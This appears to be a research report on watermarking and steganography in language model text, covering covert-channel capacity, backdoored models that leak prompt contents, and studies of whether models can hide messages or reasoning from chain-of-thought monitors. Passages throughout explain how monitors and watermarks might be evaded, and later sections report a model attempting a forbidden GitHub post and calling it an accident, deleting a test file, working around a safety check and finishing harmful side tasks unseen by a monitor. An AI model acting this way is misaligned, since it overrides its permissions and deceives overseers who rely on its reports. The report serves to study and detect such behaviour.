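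Watermarking and steganography differ in purpose and in what the receiver needs. A developer can announce a watermark publicly, and mainly needs it to survive editing and work on any prompt, including hostile ones. A steganographer needs secrecy above all, and as Fernandez notes, the field sacrifices robustness to get it. A green-list watermark detector needs only the key and the text, whereas Kirchenbauer and colleagues observe that Meteor, a well-known steganographic system, requires the sender and receiver to share the same language model.

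The largest difference is in capacity. According to Rinberg and colleagues, even the highest-capacity watermarks embed only about one bit per block of text, where a block holds roughly 128 bits of entropy. Steganography that can assume nobody edits the text can use nearly all of the entropy. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Forensics for Generative Models*, measured about 3.4 bits of entropy per token in text from Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small open model. A 200-token passage would then hold about 680 bits, which is enough for five bits of robust watermark or a hidden message of some 85 characters. (The five is a rough figure, since the multi-bit scheme MPAC tries to fit 8 to 32 bits into the same length.)

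*Covert Multi-bit LLM Watermarking* (2026) proves an exact limit for an idealised case in which the message must leave the model's output distribution unchanged:

C = max [ I(U; X) − I(U; S) ]

Here X is a token, S is the state of the model, which determines the token's probabilities, and U is the coded symbol the writer wants to convey. Mutual information, I, is the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. The first term is what a reader learns about the symbol from the token, and the second is what the writer loses by fitting the symbol to a state the reader cannot see. The difference can never exceed the entropy of the token given the state, and it equals that entropy when the symbol is the token itself. The message can therefore use all of the model's entropy, even though the reader does not know the probabilities. However, the construction needs about one shared secret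 bit for every bit of message. The theorem also assumes that the states are independent of each other and that the writer knows them all in advance, and neither is true of real prose.

*Neural Linguistic Steganography* (Ziegler, Deng and Rush, 2019) came close to full capacity in practice with GPT-2. The model only supplied word probabilities. A separate program used them to choose words that encoded the message, and the receiver decoded it with the same model. At around 4 bits per word, the text was statistically almost identical to ordinary GPT-2 output. However, GPT-2 at full randomness wrote odd prose. People found the sentences as plausible as human ones only after the text was made more predictable, which reduced the capacity to about 1 bit per word.

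Such systems are also fragile. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (Yan, Chu and colleagues, 2026) lists several practical obstacles. For example, the receiver's software may split the text into different tokens than the sender's did, or the two computers may not reproduce the same calculations exactly. Either problem can garble the message even if nobody interferes with it.

### Simmons's prisoners

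The idea of hiding a message inside a mark of authenticity is much older than language models. The cryptographer Gustavus Simmons posed the prisoners' problem in 1983 and published it in 1984. As Yan and colleagues retell it, two prisoners want to plan an escape, but all their messages pass through a warden who blocks anything suspicious.

In Simmons's version, the prisoners also fear that the warden will forge or alter their letters, so they insist on adding to each letter a code that proves who wrote it. The warden agrees because he can still read every letter in full. But the prisoners have arranged for several codes to be valid for the same letter, and the sender's choice of code conveys a separate message. Simmons called this a subliminal channel.

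Each bit the prisoners hide this way doubles a forger's chance of faking the seal. Suppose each code is 20 bits long and only one is valid for a given letter. A forger who guesses then succeeds about once in a million attempts. If the prisoners make 16 codes valid, so that the choice among them carries 4 bits, the forger succeeds once in 65,536 attempts.

A watermarked language model's situation resembles this prison in some ways. But Simmons's prisoner makes the seal and can pick among the valid ones, while the sampler, rather than the language model, makes the watermark.

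Discussions of AI and hidden messages often conflate three claims that need separate evidence. A model might write a message into the developer's watermark. It might send a message alongside the watermark, through choices it controls. Or it might produce a private pattern that merely resembles a watermark, whether or not the developer uses one.

### Writing into the developer's watermark

To hide a message in the developer's watermark, the sender must know the key, which a model normally lacks, or control the sampler. The receiver must have the key or access to the detector. A zero-bit mark such as Anthropic's can only be present or absent, so even a sender with complete control over it could convey only one bit per passage, and few people can use Anthropic's detector.

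A multi-bit mark has more room for a hidden message. The closest published demonstration is the displacement attack by Batorski, Spurek and Swoboda, in which anyone with the decoder would in effect have received 8 or 16 chosen bits. But a separate program, not the language model, steered the choice of words. No published study appears to show a model writing into a keyed watermark on its own initiative or without such a program.

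A person who takes over the sampler is much better placed to hide a message. Rinberg and colleagues consider an attacker who controls the server on which a model runs and smuggles out the model's weights by hiding them in ordinary answers. A sampler with a known seed should always make the same choices, so in their defence a separate, trusted server repeats the calculation and checks whether an untampered sampler could have produced each token. The match is never perfect, because computers round numbers slightly differently from run to run, and an attacker can still hide a little information within the differences the check has to allow. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the check reduced the information an attacker could smuggle out to less than 0.5 per cent of the original amount, so a theft that would have taken about a day would take more than 200 days.

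This check protects against a dishonest sampler but not against the network itself. Rinberg and colleagues say it does not cover a model that reveals its weights as part of its intended behaviour. The same applies to any message that comes from the network's own probabilities, because the trusted server runs the same network, gets the same probabilities and finds nothing wrong.

### A private pattern

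A model with a private pattern doesn't need the developer's key. The sender and receiver both have to know the rule that defines the pattern, such as a preference for one set of words over another, and the sender has to be able to follow it while still writing sensibly. Researchers have shown that models can follow such a rule, at least when people supply it. Dasgupta and colleagues, for example, had models mark their replies on instruction, although those marks carried no message beyond their own presence.

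In 2026 an amateur researcher, working on a project for an AI safety course, divided the vocabulary of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct into two fixed sets, red and blue, and trained the model to favour one set or the other when its system prompt named a colour. Training took about an hour and a half on a single GPU. Afterwards the model produced the pattern with an ordinary sampler. A rule that only counted tokens told red responses from blue ones with 81.92 per cent accuracy. If both kinds of mistake are equally common, each response conveys about a third of a bit.

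The researcher then used the pattern to pass on answers to questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark that usually offers ten options per question. For 200 questions, the model rewrote the correct option in red mode and the others in blue. Picking the option with the most red tokens identified the correct answer in 12.2 per cent of cases before the rewriting, which is near chance, and in 44.4 per cent afterwards. If the wrong picks are spread evenly over the other options, the pattern conveys about 0.57 bits per question, out of the 3.3 bits needed to identify one option in ten.

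The result is suggestive, but it has several weaknesses as evidence of covert messaging. The split between red and blue was fixed and had no key, so an observer with enough samples could work it out. The researcher had first tried an arbitrary split, then replaced it with one that was easier for the model to learn. The researcher also told the model which colour to use for each option, so it never had to decide what to send. The model often turned short phrases into long sentences, which gave the pattern more room but would look odd to anyone who knew the original. The researcher had planned to have a second model watch for suspicious wording, but ran out of time and left it out of the final test.

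In an earlier trial without any training, a larger model followed a code written into its prompt, and the success rate rose from 50 to 100 per cent. That trial covered only seven questions.

*TrojanStego* (Meier, Wahle and colleagues, 2025) is a larger and more careful study. It describes an attacker who trains an open model to hide part of its prompt in its choice of words, then publishes the model as a helpful tool. If a company used the model on confidential documents and made any of the output public, the attacker could recover part of their contents with only that text and the decoding rule.

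The secrets in the experiments were four letters long, or 32 bits. On prompts that had appeared in training, a Llama model with eight billion parameters conveyed a new secret without error in 87.4 per cent of its responses. On unfamiliar prompts, the figure fell to 56.1 per cent, although 97.1 per cent of the bits were correct. For Ministral 8B, the figures were 78.0 per cent on training prompts and 59.7 per cent on unfamiliar ones. The results on unfamiliar prompts are the better guide to real use, since an attacker cannot know in advance what a victim will ask.

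The hidden messages also left traces. Meier and colleagues told readers that some texts came from a tampered model, and had three readers vote on each text. The majority was right about 80 per cent of the time when judging single texts, and 86 to 91 per cent when comparing a tampered text with a clean one. Strange spellings and capital letters often gave the tampered texts away. Readers with no reason to be suspicious would probably do worse. The fully retrained Llama also scored 11.3 per cent lower on two standard benchmarks and 19.4 per cent lower on a test of following precise instructions, as expected if the hidden rule sometimes kept it from choosing the best word.

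These experiments show that a network can learn to produce a private pattern and keep most of its ordinary abilities. In all of them, people chose the rule and arranged for the receiver to know it. To communicate this way, two models would first have to agree on a rule, and none of the experiments tested whether they could.

Information can also get into a text without any rule. In *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026), models received a secret word, were told not to reveal it, and then wrote a short story. The word never appeared, but the stories still contained clues that a second model could use to try to guess it. One model, told to actively hide the word "patience", wrote about a furious day trader smashing furniture. A reader might well work out the secret from that story, even though the model shared no code with anyone. The fact that information can be extracted from a model's text is therefore,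 on its own, poor evidence that the model was sending a message.

### Whether two signals can share a text

Suppose a model has a private pattern and its developer also watermarks its output. The sender and receiver need only their own rule, and knowing the watermark key makes no difference to them. No published experiment appears to have tested how a model's hidden message and a developer's watermark affect each other in the same text, but information theory gives some idea.

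Li and colleagues treat whatever a watermark carries as a single quantity. If S is the secret in the mark, such as a user's identity, then the token at position t contributes

ν(t) = I(S; X_t | X_<t)

bits, meaning what that token reveals about S beyond what the earlier tokens already revealed. The sum over all positions is the most that any decoder can recover, however clever it is. A developer who wants the mark both to identify one of N users and to carry a payload of ℓ bits has to pay for both from this sum. For a mark that may shift each token's probabilities only by a limited amount Δ, also measured in bits, the limit for a long text of n tokens is approximately

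log₂ N + ℓ ≤ nΔ

This formula describes one designer dividing a budget. It does not directly cover a rival sender, because the developer sets the limit Δ to protect quality, and a model with its own message could exceed it. But both signals still depend on free choices, and the entropy of the text limits the number of those choices.

A green-list watermark leaves most of the text's entropy unused. In Li and colleagues' tests on GPT-2, each doubling of the number of possible users required about 2.3 more tokens to tell them apart, so the mark carried roughly 0.43 bits per token. GPT-2's text had about 5.5 bits of entropy per token, of which the watermark used about 8 per cent.

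In Aaronson's method, by contrast, the key, the context and the probabilities together determine which token is chosen. Li and colleagues describe this whole family of samplers as nearly deterministic given the key. Anyone who wanted to hide a message in the draw would have to replace tokens selected using the key, which would weaken the watermark.

The remaining place to hide a message is in the network's probabilities. If a message requires "grey", the network can make that word almost certain, so the watermark can no longer use that choice. Suppose a text has 2,000 tokens, of which 700 are choices between two equally likely words and the rest are forced, and the watermark uses a green list with γ = 0.25 and δ = 2. Without a message, the expected z-score is about 5.2. If a 32-bit message settles 32 of the free choices, the score falls only to about 4.9, and the detector still finds the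 watermark at the usual threshold of 4. If the message settles half of the free choices, the score drops to about 2.6, too low for detection. The watermark detector would therefore not reveal a short message, and a long one would show up only as a weak or missing watermark, which can have many innocent causes.

The watermark can also interfere with the message. Suppose a private pattern only shifts the odds, giving "grey" a 60 per cent chance and "overcast" 40. If the green list contains "overcast" but not "grey", the chance of "grey" falls to 17 per cent. A near-certain word would barely be affected. The version of SynthID-Text that preserves probabilities on average should disturb a hidden pattern about as much as ordinary random sampling does. Meier and colleagues' models and the amateur's Llama were already subject to that kind of noise.

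So a watermark would neither block nor reveal a model's private message, except perhaps a long one. To find such messages, a developer would need separate methods designed to detect steganography. Yan and colleagues count 60 such methods for text, but report that few use large language models so far.

Paraphrasing the text might be a simpler defence. A high-capacity message depends on exact wording, so a paraphrase would probably destroy it. If the developer used one of its own watermarked models, the new text would still be marked. A message in the text's content or structure could survive, however, because a good paraphrase preserves both.

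## What steganography tests of current models show

In the experiments on private patterns, researchers decided what the model should hide. A model with its own plan would first have to work out what to say, and if it reasoned in text its developer reads, it would have to hide that reasoning as well as the message. Recent studies test these two abilities separately and find that current models are much better at hiding a message than at hiding their reasoning.

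### Messages and reasoning

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, before they answer, and developers monitor this text for signs of misbehaviour. It is useful evidence because a model can do only a limited amount of computation for each token, so to solve a long problem it has to write down partial results and read them back. If a task needs many such steps and the text contains none, the model probably did not do the task. That inference fails if the model can carry out those steps in text that appears to be about something else.

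In *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026) distinguish steganographic reasoning from two simpler abilities. Steganographic reasoning means working through a hidden problem inside text that appears to be about another subject. Steganographic messaging means hiding a known piece of information in innocent-looking text. Encoded reasoning means reasoning in a form that readers cannot follow, without disguising it as ordinary text.

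Suppose a woman writing a letter about her garden also wants to add 17, 26, 8 and 35. If she already knows the total is 86 and words the letter so that a friend can recover it, she is messaging. If she does the sum on scrap paper in a private shorthand, she is using encoded reasoning, and anyone who finds the paper will see that it contains something they can't read. In steganographic reasoning, she has to do the sum in the letter itself. She hides 17 in the text, reads it back, adds 26, hides 43, and continues through 51 to 86, while every sentence is still about the garden. She could be good at both hiding numbers and using shorthand and still be unable to do this.

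The example also shows how a test can mislead. If she can add four numbers in her head, a letter with all the right totals shows only that she can send messages. A fair test needs a sum too long for her to do in her head, or a comparison with how well she adds without paper.

### Three ways of teaching a model to hide its working

Schulz and colleagues gave each model an ordinary request to answer, a hidden problem to solve step by step, and a rule for recording that problem's intermediate results in the ordinary answer. They switched off the model's separate reasoning, so all the written working had to go into the answer. For the messaging test, they supplied the numbers to hide, so the model had nothing to calculate. For the encoded reasoning test, they dropped the ordinary request and let the model write its working in an obviously strange form.

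One hidden problem was to track the remainder of a running total after division by two or three. A network can in principle compute this without writing anything down, so the researchers also used a shell game, in which the model follows a ball under one of five cups while the cups change places. According to a standard conjecture in complexity theory, a network of fixed size can follow the ball without notes for only a limited number of moves.

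Each model also attempted the hidden problem with no written working, and again with open reasoning. The result without working is the important baseline, because hidden notes are useful only if they help the model do better than that. A small model, GPT-5-mini, acted as the monitor. It read each answer without the last line, where the model had to state the solution to the hidden problem, and scored the answer from 1 to 10 for content that seemed to serve a purpose other than the request. The researchers called an answer covert if it scored 3 or less.

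The researchers tried to bring out the three skills by prompting, reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning. In the prompting tests, eight leading models received a description of the rule and two worked examples. Claude models were missing from most of these tests because they often refused. Several models could hide supplied numbers accurately without alerting the monitor. When the task was to hide reasoning, essentially every model was accurate or covert, but not both. The first few values were right and the rest were no better than guesses, which suggests that the models worked out a few steps internally, wrote them down, and never used what they had written.

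On the shell game, no model beat its baseline with hidden reasoning, and varying the number of examples given to GPT-5.5 in a follow-up test did not change this. With prompting, only GPT-5.5 beat its baseline on the game using encoded reasoning, although Schulz and colleagues describe models as learning encoded reasoning under all three methods.

The researchers trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mid-sized open model, with reinforcement learning. A program decoded each answer, rewarded correct values and deducted reward if the monitor was suspicious. The model learned encoded reasoning almost at once and messaging within about a hundred training steps. After 760 training steps, its hidden reasoning was only 69 per cent accurate on a five-step problem where guessing gives 50 per cent. Its errors were roughly those of a model that gets the first two values right and guesses the other three, which would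 average 70 per cent. When the researchers let the model invent its own rule, its accuracy at hidden reasoning rose only just above chance.

Reinforcement learning can reward only what a model happens to try. Supervised fine-tuning avoids this problem by training the model on examples of correct hidden working. The table shows how many training steps six models needed to encode 95 per cent of the values correctly.

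| Model | Running total: messaging | Running total: hidden reasoning | Shell game: messaging | Shell game: hidden reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 500 | 10,200 | 700 | not by 1,400 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 700 | 6,800 | 500 | 2,300 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 1,000 | not by 10,000 | 800 | 1,900 |
| Inkling-Small | 1,100 | 3,000 | 300 | 900 |
| Lightning-30B | 2,100 | not by 21,000 | 1,900 | not by 19,000 |
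| Inkling | 1,000 | not by 2,000 | not tested | not tested |

Encoded reasoning took at most 200 training steps in every case. Hidden reasoning succeeded in six of the eleven cases, and took between 2.4 and 20 times as many steps as messaging. Two of the five failures, Inkling and Qwen on the shell game, are less informative because the researchers stopped those runs after only twice as many steps as messaging had needed. Every successful run took longer than that, so both models might have learned the skill with more training. Inkling is the largest of the six models, so the evidence that the difficulty persists in larger models is weak.

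To test whether the successful models used their hidden notes, the researchers changed one value in the middle of an answer and let the model continue. In the garden letter, this would be like changing 43 to 44 and seeing whether the woman arrives at 87. Several models carried the error forward, and others produced values that fitted neither version. After the first three or four steps, none recovered the correct sequence, although a model that had kept its own count internally would be expected to. Schulz and colleagues consider this good but not conclusive evidence that the models used their notes, since a model that finds an error in its own text is in an unfamiliar situation.

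### A task that made hiding easy

The results changed when the ordinary request was a packing puzzle, in which the model had to try several ways of packing weighted items and report the best. The particular combinations it tries along the way do not matter much, so the attempts contain many arbitrary choices.

Of nine models, only GPT-5.5 could reason covertly in this task when prompted. It recorded all 24 steps of a hidden problem without an error and got the final answer right 92 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent when it wrote no working and 50 per cent expected from guessing. This is the clearest demonstration so far of a leading model reasoning in text that appears to be about something else, although the hidden problem only required tracking a single yes-or-no value.

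Reinforcement learning also worked here. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B went from chance to perfect accuracy within about twenty steps when it was rewarded for each correct value. It learned nothing when only the final answer was rewarded, but the much larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B reached 100 per cent by step 30 under that scheme. The larger model adopted the hidden notes without a direct reward for them, because they helped it get the answer right. Rewarding only the answer is closer to how hidden reasoning might arise in ordinary training, but the prompt still told the model which rule to use.

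Schulz and colleagues suggest that the difficulty depends on how much the network has to do at once. In an ordinary answer, it must read back the last hidden value, calculate the next one, hide it, and write a sensible sentence, all in the computation for a single token. In the packing puzzle, the choice that holds the hidden value does not have to contribute to the answer, so the network has less to do. They did not test this explanation, but it fits the results well. If it is right, the transcripts of AI agents may be a good place to look for hidden reasoning, because they contain many arbitrary choices, such as variable names in code.

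The researchers regard their results as an upper limit on what models would do on their own, because they told or trained the models to hide their reasoning and gave them very simple problems. The limit is less reliable for the most capable models, which they tested only by prompting, the weakest of the three methods. They ran those tests in July 2026, and Anthropic has since released newer models, most recently those it describes in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

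Earlier experiments found that when training penalised models for what a monitor could read, the models could develop hidden messages or encoded reasoning without instruction. Schulz and colleagues' results make those findings weaker evidence that such training would lead to steganographic reasoning.

### A second test with stricter baselines

*NEST* (Karpov, 2026) used prompting alone. The models had to answer an everyday question while secretly working on arithmetic, equations or a maze. For each model, Karpov chose a difficulty level at which the model nearly always succeeded when it reasoned openly and usually failed when it answered immediately, then kept only the problems that fitted this description. Hidden reasoning should help most on these problems.

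Karpov used two baselines. In one, the model answered immediately, and in the other, it printed 400 full stops before answering. The full stops contain no information, but the network does some computation for each of them, so the second baseline shows how much extra computation helps by itself. An attempt counted as a success only if the hidden answer was right, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 monitor noticed nothing, and both baselines failed on the same problem.

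Karpov tested five models on up to four kinds of problem, with 50 attempts at each. No combination of model and problem had a success rate above 11 per cent, and most had a rate of zero. The next table compares hidden reasoning with the full stops on the problems where only one of the two worked. Hidden reasoning counted as working only if it went undetected.

| Model | Only hidden reasoning worked | Only the full stops worked |
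|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 128 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | 35 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 16 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9 | 18 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 11 | 14 |

Karpov concludes that every model did better with the full stops than with hidden reasoning. The results clearly support this for the three Claude models. For the two GPT models, the difference is small enough that it could be due to chance, though the counts give no sign that hidden reasoning helped. Some failures also reflect unwillingness more than inability, because the models sometimes refused, or ignored the instruction and reasoned openly. Claude Opus 4.7 refused even the preliminary test, so the comparison excludes it.

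In a separate experiment, 34 models had to hide a sequence of numbers without calculating anything. Claude Opus 4.5 did best. With sequences of four digits in total, it hid 92 per cent of the numbers correctly and got the whole sequence right in 54 per cent of its attempts. With 16 digits, it hid only 29 per cent of the numbers correctly and never got a whole sequence right. It did much better when every number was a single digit, hiding sequences of eight without error. The monitor missed at least 88 per cent of the hidden sequences from the three models Karpov tested against it, and about 99 per cent of the single-digit sequences from Opus 4.5.

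Newer Claude models tended to be better at this than older ones. The average share of correct numbers rose from 43 per cent for Opus 4 to 55 per cent for Opus 4.5. The GPT-5 models did worse than GPT-4.1, partly because they refused more often, so a low score does not always mean low ability.

Both studies find that leading models can hide short messages when given a rule, and that prompting rarely gets them to reason in hidden form. This agreement is fairly strong evidence because the researchers used different rules, problems and monitors. However, accuracy stayed near 100 per cent through all ten hidden values in Schulz and colleagues' tests, while in Karpov's it fell steeply as the sequences grew longer. The figures therefore depend on the rule, and neither study gives a general limit on how much a model can hide.

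Schulz and colleagues saw hidden reasoning succeed when the task was convenient, like the packing puzzle, and when the model was trained. Karpov tested neither condition, so a negative result from prompting alone is weak evidence about what a model could do after training.

### Measuring hidden information without a sample of innocent text

In both studies, the researchers knew the rule and could check what a model had hidden. A developer who suspects that a model is using an unknown rule can't do this, and the standard definition of steganography is little help. Under that definition, a message is securely hidden if nobody can tell the text from ordinary text of the same kind, so detecting one requires knowing what ordinary text looks like.

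A developer can compare a watermarked model's output with that of the same model with the watermark turned off, but a model that hides information through its own probabilities has no unmodified version to compare against. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* that collecting samples of the model's innocent reasoning would be circular, because one would first have to know which samples were innocent. Samples from another model might not help, because models differ in how they normally reason. Odd wording is also an unreliable sign of hidden information. OpenAI's o3 model sometimes wrote its reasoning in strange vocabulary, and researchers could not tell whether this was a code or a harmless by-product of training.

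Anwar and colleagues propose looking at what readers can do with a text. They compare a receiver, who may know the code, with a sentinel, a trusted reader of similar ability who does not. Both attempt the same task, once with the text and once without it. If U is a reader's score, the information that reader can use is

I = U(with the text) − U(without the text)

and the steganographic gap is the difference between the two readers:

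gap = I(receiver) − I(sentinel)

Dividing the gap by I(receiver) gives the share of the useful information that only the receiver can access. A value of 0 means the sentinel benefits as much as the receiver, and 1 means it doesn't benefit at all.

In one experiment, researchers trained a model to track a coin through a series of flips, using four code words in place of "heads" and "tails". Reading its own notes raised the model's accuracy by 52 percentage points. A sentinel model that had learned two of the four code words gained 37 points from the same notes, which gives a normalised gap of 1 − 37/52, or 0.29. For a sentinel that had learned none, the gap was 0.92. This gap shrank when the sentinel had more time to think, because it then often worked out the code.

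The measure also distinguishes a secret code from an open one. In another experiment, a model that wrote summaries of loan applications learned to use a negative tone for English applicants and a positive tone for Welsh applicants, without naming their nationality. A second model predicted the loan decisions from the summaries at least as well as the first did, because anyone can read tone. The gap was therefore not positive, so by this measure the summaries were not steganographic, although their tone conveyed a bias that the text did not state.

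Anwar and colleagues treat "encoded" and "steganographic" reasoning as the same thing. Their measure doesn't depend on whether a text looks innocent, so an obvious cipher can produce as large a gap as a well-hidden message. A gap can also arise when nothing is hidden, if the sentinel is less able than the receiver. They recommend trying several sentinels of different ability to see whether the gap persists.

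The developer must also choose the right task for the comparison. In one test, a simple cipher disguised words but left numbers unchanged. The gap was near zero when the task was to solve a mathematics problem, but large when it was to find remarks about being under evaluation. A hidden instruction that takes effect only after the test would produce no gap. The receiver could also eliminate the gap by deliberately doing badly, though it would have to judge how badly, since ignoring its own notes altogether might look suspicious.

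If the task were to say whether a particular company's model wrote the text, a keyed watermark would itself produce a gap, because only a reader with the key could answer. An auditor would avoid this confusion by using the writing model as the receiver, since it does not have the key.

### What developers check

Anthropic has tested for encoded content in the reasoning of its own models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the safety report it published with the model in April, describes the test as follows:

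1. Anthropic collected 9,000 mathematics transcripts from the model's reinforcement learning, each with the model's written reasoning.
2. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, paraphrased the reasoning. This should remove most information hidden in the choice of words or punctuation.
3. Anthropic fine-tuned one copy of the base model on the original reasoning and another copy on the paraphrases.
4. It compared the two copies on a set of mathematics problems.

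If the original wording had contained useful hidden reasoning, the copy trained on it should have done better, but the two scores were very similar. Anthropic concludes that people can probably understand most of the information the model uses in its mathematical reasoning.

This is decent evidence against a specific kind of code, one that helps with mathematics, that a paraphrase destroys, and that the base model could learn from 9,000 examples. Anwar and colleagues object that some codes survive paraphrasing, and that the base model might fail to learn a code that the original model used. Schulz and colleagues' results support the second objection, since several of their models needed thousands of training steps to learn hidden reasoning under a single simple rule. The test could also suggest a code where none exists, if the paraphrase drops a legitimate step of the argument and so makes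 the original look better.

The test also covers only mathematics and used reasoning from an earlier stage of training, though Anthropic expects similar results from the final model. It would not detect a message to another system if the message did not help solve the problems. It also cannot reveal what a model leaves out of its reasoning, and Anthropic warns that Mythos Preview may not always write down things a monitor would need to know.

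Omission may be a more practical way to hide something than a code, because a model that can do a task with hardly any written reasoning has little reasoning to hide. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports tests in which the model had to complete a harmful side task without alerting a monitor that read everything it wrote. In one set of tests on Linux computers, Mythos 5.1 succeeded in about 22 per cent of attempts without extended reasoning and 13 per cent with it. The most effective prompts told it to write very little and never mention the side task.

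The September card's table of contents lists no comparison of original and paraphrased reasoning, though Anthropic may still make one. The card does report how well the model can control its reasoning text on request, for example by avoiding a certain word while answering difficult questions. Mythos 5.1 did this better than every earlier Claude model except Mythos Preview, which Anthropic takes as weak evidence that its reasoning has become harder to monitor. Schulz and colleagues list three possible reasons why nobody has yet observed steganographic reasoning in a deployed model: models have limited control of this kind, training doesn't pressure them to hide anything, and the skill itself is difficult. If models are getting better at controlling their reasoning, the first of these safeguards is weakening.

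Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but lists as a limitation that these capabilities may be stronger than the company believes. One reason for doubt is that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found internal signs of the model treating the situation as a test, and letting this influence a substantive choice, in 43 per cent of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. It is unclear in which direction this changes the model's behaviour, or whether it affects tests of steganography.

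In April 2026, Anwar and colleagues wrote that Anthropic was the only leading developer to have publicly reported tests to rule out encoded reasoning. Outsiders cannot run the same test on a commercial model, because the test requires the base model and the full, unedited reasoning.

### From hidden messages to watermarks

These tests measure how well a model can hide a message using a rule it knows. That skill does not help the model learn the pattern of a keyed watermark, so a high score is not evidence that it could strip or forge one.

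Schulz and colleagues also gave the model feedback, using reinforcement learning to reward it for every value it hid correctly. To learn a keyed watermark's pattern in the same way, a model would need the detector's score for each attempt.

The prompting tests also left out random sampling, the step that produces a watermark. Schulz and colleagues set the temperature to 0, which left no random draws to mark. The tests therefore did not check whether hidden messages could survive random sampling or share a text with a watermark.

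One of Anthropic's own tests bears more directly on whether a model can control its own probabilities, as it would need to do to weaken its watermark. Anthropic asked models to take a harmless action, such as using a certain variable name, in 1 per cent of cases. With no source of randomness in the prompt, neither Mythos Preview nor Mythos 5.1 did so in 4,000 attempts. When a prompt encouraged Mythos Preview to devise a method, it usually chose numbers such as 73, 47 or 42, which Jang and colleagues found that other models also chose most often. This suggests that even very capable models have poor control over their probabilities in short answers, although such predictable answers hold little of a watermark anyway.

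Hidden reasoning and watermarks compete for the same free choices. But GPT-5.5 recorded only 24 yes-or-no values in the packing puzzle, fewer than the 32 bits that barely weakened the green-list watermark in the earlier example of a 2,000-token text. A text of that length could therefore hide a chain of reasoning as long as GPT-5.5's and still be detected as watermarked.

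## When removing or faking a mark counts as deliberate

In nearly all the experiments so far, researchers told the models what to hide, copy or remove, so the reason for the models' behavior was known. The reason is unclear when an agent's ordinary work has a missing or false mark. A detector score can't show whether the agent acted deliberately, because innocent editing can lower the score as much as an attempt to hide.

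### A working test

It seems reasonable to call the removal or faking of a mark deliberate if three conditions hold:

1. Awareness: the model represents the mark, meaning that its written reasoning or internal activity contains the information that the mark exists and that the action would affect it.
2. Effect: the action removes, alters or adds the mark.
3. Dependence: the model would have acted differently if the action had not had that effect.

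A driver who takes a muddy track because it is shorter may know that the mud will hide the number plate, but would take the track even if it were dry. A driver who smears mud on the plate to get past a speed camera wouldn't do so if the camera could read through mud. Even if both drivers know the mud will hide the plate, only the second driver's action depends on that effect. Applying this test doesn't require a judgment about consciousness or blame.

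A model without the key or a detector cannot tell whether its rewording changed a keyed watermark. The test for deliberateness therefore has to be whether the model's action depends on the effect it expects. An agent that rewrites a text to remove a watermark that was never there has still made a deliberate attempt, even though it had no effect.

Since models pick their words and actions partly at random, dependence is a difference between two probabilities:

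D = P(action, if the model expects it to change the mark) − P(action, if the model expects no change)

Everything else has to stay the same. Suppose an agent has finished a draft and may send it to an outside rewriting service before submitting it. In 200 runs, its instructions mention that the service removes the watermark, and in another 200 that the watermark survives. If the agent uses the service 60 times in the first set and 56 in the second, D is 2 percentage points, with a standard error of about 4.5, so there is no evidence that its choice depends on whether the watermark is removed. If it uses the service 60 times and 10 times, D is 25 points, or about seven standard errors. A clearly negative D would mean that the model avoids actions that remove marks.

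A D near zero is weaker evidence than a large D. An agent that would have used the service anyway to improve its style will use it in both sets of runs, even if removing the watermark was also a goal. A researcher can reduce this problem by giving the agent a draft that needs no editing.

### Evidence about a model's reasons

A model's written reasoning is the easiest evidence to collect. It can show awareness, and sometimes also dependence if the model writes down why it is doing something, but the stated reason may be false. Anthropic describes an earlier version of Mythos Preview that had read-only permission but tried to post a comment on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The command it used also printed a claim that nothing was really being posted. After the system denied the command, the model called it an accident, which is hard to believe given the printed message.

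The model's written reasoning may also omit the real reason for an action, or mention a mark that had no influence on the action. Training can make this worse if it rewards or penalises what the model writes in its reasoning. Anthropic reports that technical errors exposed the reasoning to such rewards or penalties in a small fraction of Mythos 5's training episodes.

Only controlled variation, as in the rewriting service example, measures dependence directly. Rare behaviour requires a shortcut, because a researcher could repeat a task thousands of times without seeing the behaviour once. To study destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission, Anthropic took transcripts containing them, cut each one just before the action, and had an earlier version of Mythos Preview continue from there. The model was less likely to do damage when it deliberated first. A researcher could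 use the same method for marks by changing one fact about the mark at the cut. However, the earlier part of the transcript would remain, so the model might just finish a plan it had already begun.

Changing one fact can also change more than the researcher intended. A sentence about a watermark may cue the model to follow a rule or suggest that it is being tested. In about 29 per cent of transcripts from its main behavioural tests of Mythos Preview, Anthropic found internal signs that the model had considered the possibility that it was being tested.

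Interpretability, the study of a model's internal activity, can reveal awareness that the model's written reasoning omits. Anthropic used two tools for this. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks the activity into features, each of which tends to respond to a recognisable concept. An activation verbaliser is a model trained to describe the activity at a single token in words. Anthropic warns that the verbaliser may invent details, and trusts a concept more when it appears at many tokens.

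The tools sometimes give different results. In one training episode, Mythos Preview deleted a test file despite instructions not to modify test files. The verbaliser described thoughts about a grader at roughly 10 per cent of the tokens, but the autoencoder showed no feature for graders. Anthropic suspects that the autoencoder was too small to have learned one.

Finding a concept also does not establish what the model was using it for. When Mythos Preview worked around a safety check, features for secrecy and policy violations became active, while the verbaliser described the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concludes that the features tracked the act of getting around a check, not a belief that doing so was wrong. Similarly, an active watermark feature would be unremarkable if the prompt had just mentioned a watermark.

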